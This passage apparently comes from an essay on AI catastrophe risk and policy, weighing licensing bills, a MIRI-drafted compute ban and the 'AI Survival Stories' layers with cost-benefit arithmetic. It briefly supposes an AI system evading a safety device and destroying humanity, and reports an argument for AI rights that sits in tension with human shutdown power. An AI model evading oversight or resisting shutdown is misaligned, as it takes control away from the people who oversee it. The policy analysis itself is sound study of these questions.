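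Licensing is more burdensome. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff proposed in December 2026, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that independent organizations would verify the models under this act, while the rival SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. They add that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the law would add much less burden than licensing would in a country with no approval process, but it would also remove less risk.

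Whether skeptics should support a license could depend on how long approval takes. If a year's halt costs $3 trillion, then the licensing system's $500 billion cost is equivalent to a permanent lag of two months. With a one-month lag, the license would break even at a catastrophe probability of about 0.15%, just above the skeptics' estimate. If the lag were less than about three and a half weeks, they should accept the license. A senator trying to win over skeptics might therefore achieve more by speeding up approval than by trying to raise their estimate of the risk, provided that the faster tests still caught the dangerous models.

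A ban on superintelligence is the most expensive of these measures. Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill for one in September 2026, but senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). That month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and joined Anthropic in promising to slow down, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

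Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an international version. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could legally repeat it. Inspectors would monitor every collection of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also prohibit some research on algorithms and could last for decades.

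Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and would justify the ban. They acknowledge that the ban would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the United States' lead, and would risk leaking sensitive information. They also acknowledge that it could lead to authoritarian rule in some ways, though they think the present course is more likely to do so.

If the risk is 10%, the case for a ban is strong as long as AI's benefits are moderate. A 20-year ban that removes 90% of the risk and costs $3 trillion a year breaks even at a risk of about 2%. But if AI would have doubled US output during those years, the ban costs about $29 trillion a year and breaks even at 19%, so a 10% risk no longer justifies it. The skeptics should reject the ban in both cases. By their estimates, its entire safety benefit would be canceled if the ban added 0.11 percentage points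 of risk, for example by leading to authoritarian rule that ends in irreversible collapse. So two people who both put the risk at 10% can disagree about the ban because they expect different benefits from AI if it goes well.

### Different reasons for expecting to survive

People can also share a p(doom) and disagree about policy because they expect different things to keep humanity safe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive:

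- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

They treat these as four layers of protection and estimate the chance that each one fails if the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the four chances gives p(doom) over a few thousand years, which for them includes near-extinction and people losing control of their own lives. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, p(doom) is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000.

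Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk, but their own formula requires less confidence than this suggests. If each layer has about a 75% chance of preventing catastrophe, the risk falls to the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 81% is enough for the skeptics' 0.12%. Thorstad's figure would require about 98%. Low estimates are harder to defend over a long period, however. If the superforecasters' average risk of about 1 in 20,000 a year continued for 2,000 years, it would add up to nearly 10%.

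Two invented optimists show how much a single number can hide. Both have a p(doom) of 0.38%:

| Chance that each layer works if the earlier ones fail | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 99% | 20% |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 5% |
| Alignment | 35% | 95% |
| Oversight | 35% | 90% |

Ana thinks researchers will never build dangerously powerful AI, so she sees little reason to prepare for it and would rather spend money on misinformation and other ordinary harms. Ben thinks researchers probably will build it and that engineers will make it safe, so he wants the engineers to have the money and time to do that. If both learned that no technical barrier existed, Ana's estimate would rise from 0.38% to 38%, and Ben's from 0.38% to about 0.48%. AI progress since 2022 should therefore have worried people like Ana far more than people like Ben. The tournament's medians don't show how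 many superforecasters resembled each of them.

The four stories can also require opposite policies. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would most plausibly follow an accident. Stanciuc reports that Senator Mark Warner described Congress similarly to the Associated Press, saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." In Cappelen and colleagues' example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and ten years later a more powerful system evades the device and destroys humanity.

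Preventing small accidents can therefore have a hidden drawback for people who are counting on a ban. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for one. They don't conclude that anyone should let accidents happen, since an accident does direct harm and may not lead to a ban. They also say the drawback gives people who are counting on a ban a reason to prefer liability after an accident to licenses that prevent it. On that view, the SAFE AI Act's liability rules are more attractive than the MONITOR Act's approval process. Someone like Ben, who trusts testing and oversight, could reasonably prefer the approvals.

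Alignment and oversight can also conflict. Cappelen and colleagues argue that if AI systems are neither friendly nor hostile by nature, it may be safer to treat them as partners and give them rights, because attempts to dominate them could provoke conflict. But oversight depends on people keeping the power to shut the systems down. Ben, who expects both layers to work, might have to decide which to rely on.

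### Asking for a policy instead of a probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the most pessimistic people in this debate, wishes people would stop exchanging p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he compares the figures to astrological signs. He complains that people with the same number may have very different models of the world, as Ana and Ben do, and that most people have no training in stating probabilities. He says the useful number is the probability of doom given some particular action. The break-even calculation requires such probabilities, because the risk an action removes is the difference between the risk without it and the risk with it.

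Yudkowsky suggests asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Talking about policies had helped one reader in a different dispute. He and another man were getting nowhere on the value of free speech, but they quickly agreed once he described the rules he wanted for social media. Something similar might happen with AI, since a skeptic and a worried researcher could both support incident reports.

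Other readers thought the question had as many problems as p(doom). It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and a treaty is very different from a US regulation or a decision by 20 laboratory employees. It also draws attention to one dramatic measure when several modest ones might work better together. One reader, who saw no virtue in doing the minimum, compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. No policy could have guaranteed that, and asking which policies best supported peace would have been more useful.

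The most important objection here is that "prevent" doesn't specify how much risk may remain, which could be a 10% chance of extinction, 1%, or 0.1%. The post's author guessed that a reasonable standard would be a risk from AI no higher than the background risk from nuclear war. If that background is the superforecasters' 0.074% estimate for extinction by nuclear war, a sufficient policy would have to remove about four-fifths of the 0.38% risk they assign to AI, about two-fifths of the skeptics' risk, and more than 99% of the concerned group's. On Thorstad's estimate, the risk already meets the standard, so the minimum policy would be to do nothing, which the author accepts as an answer.
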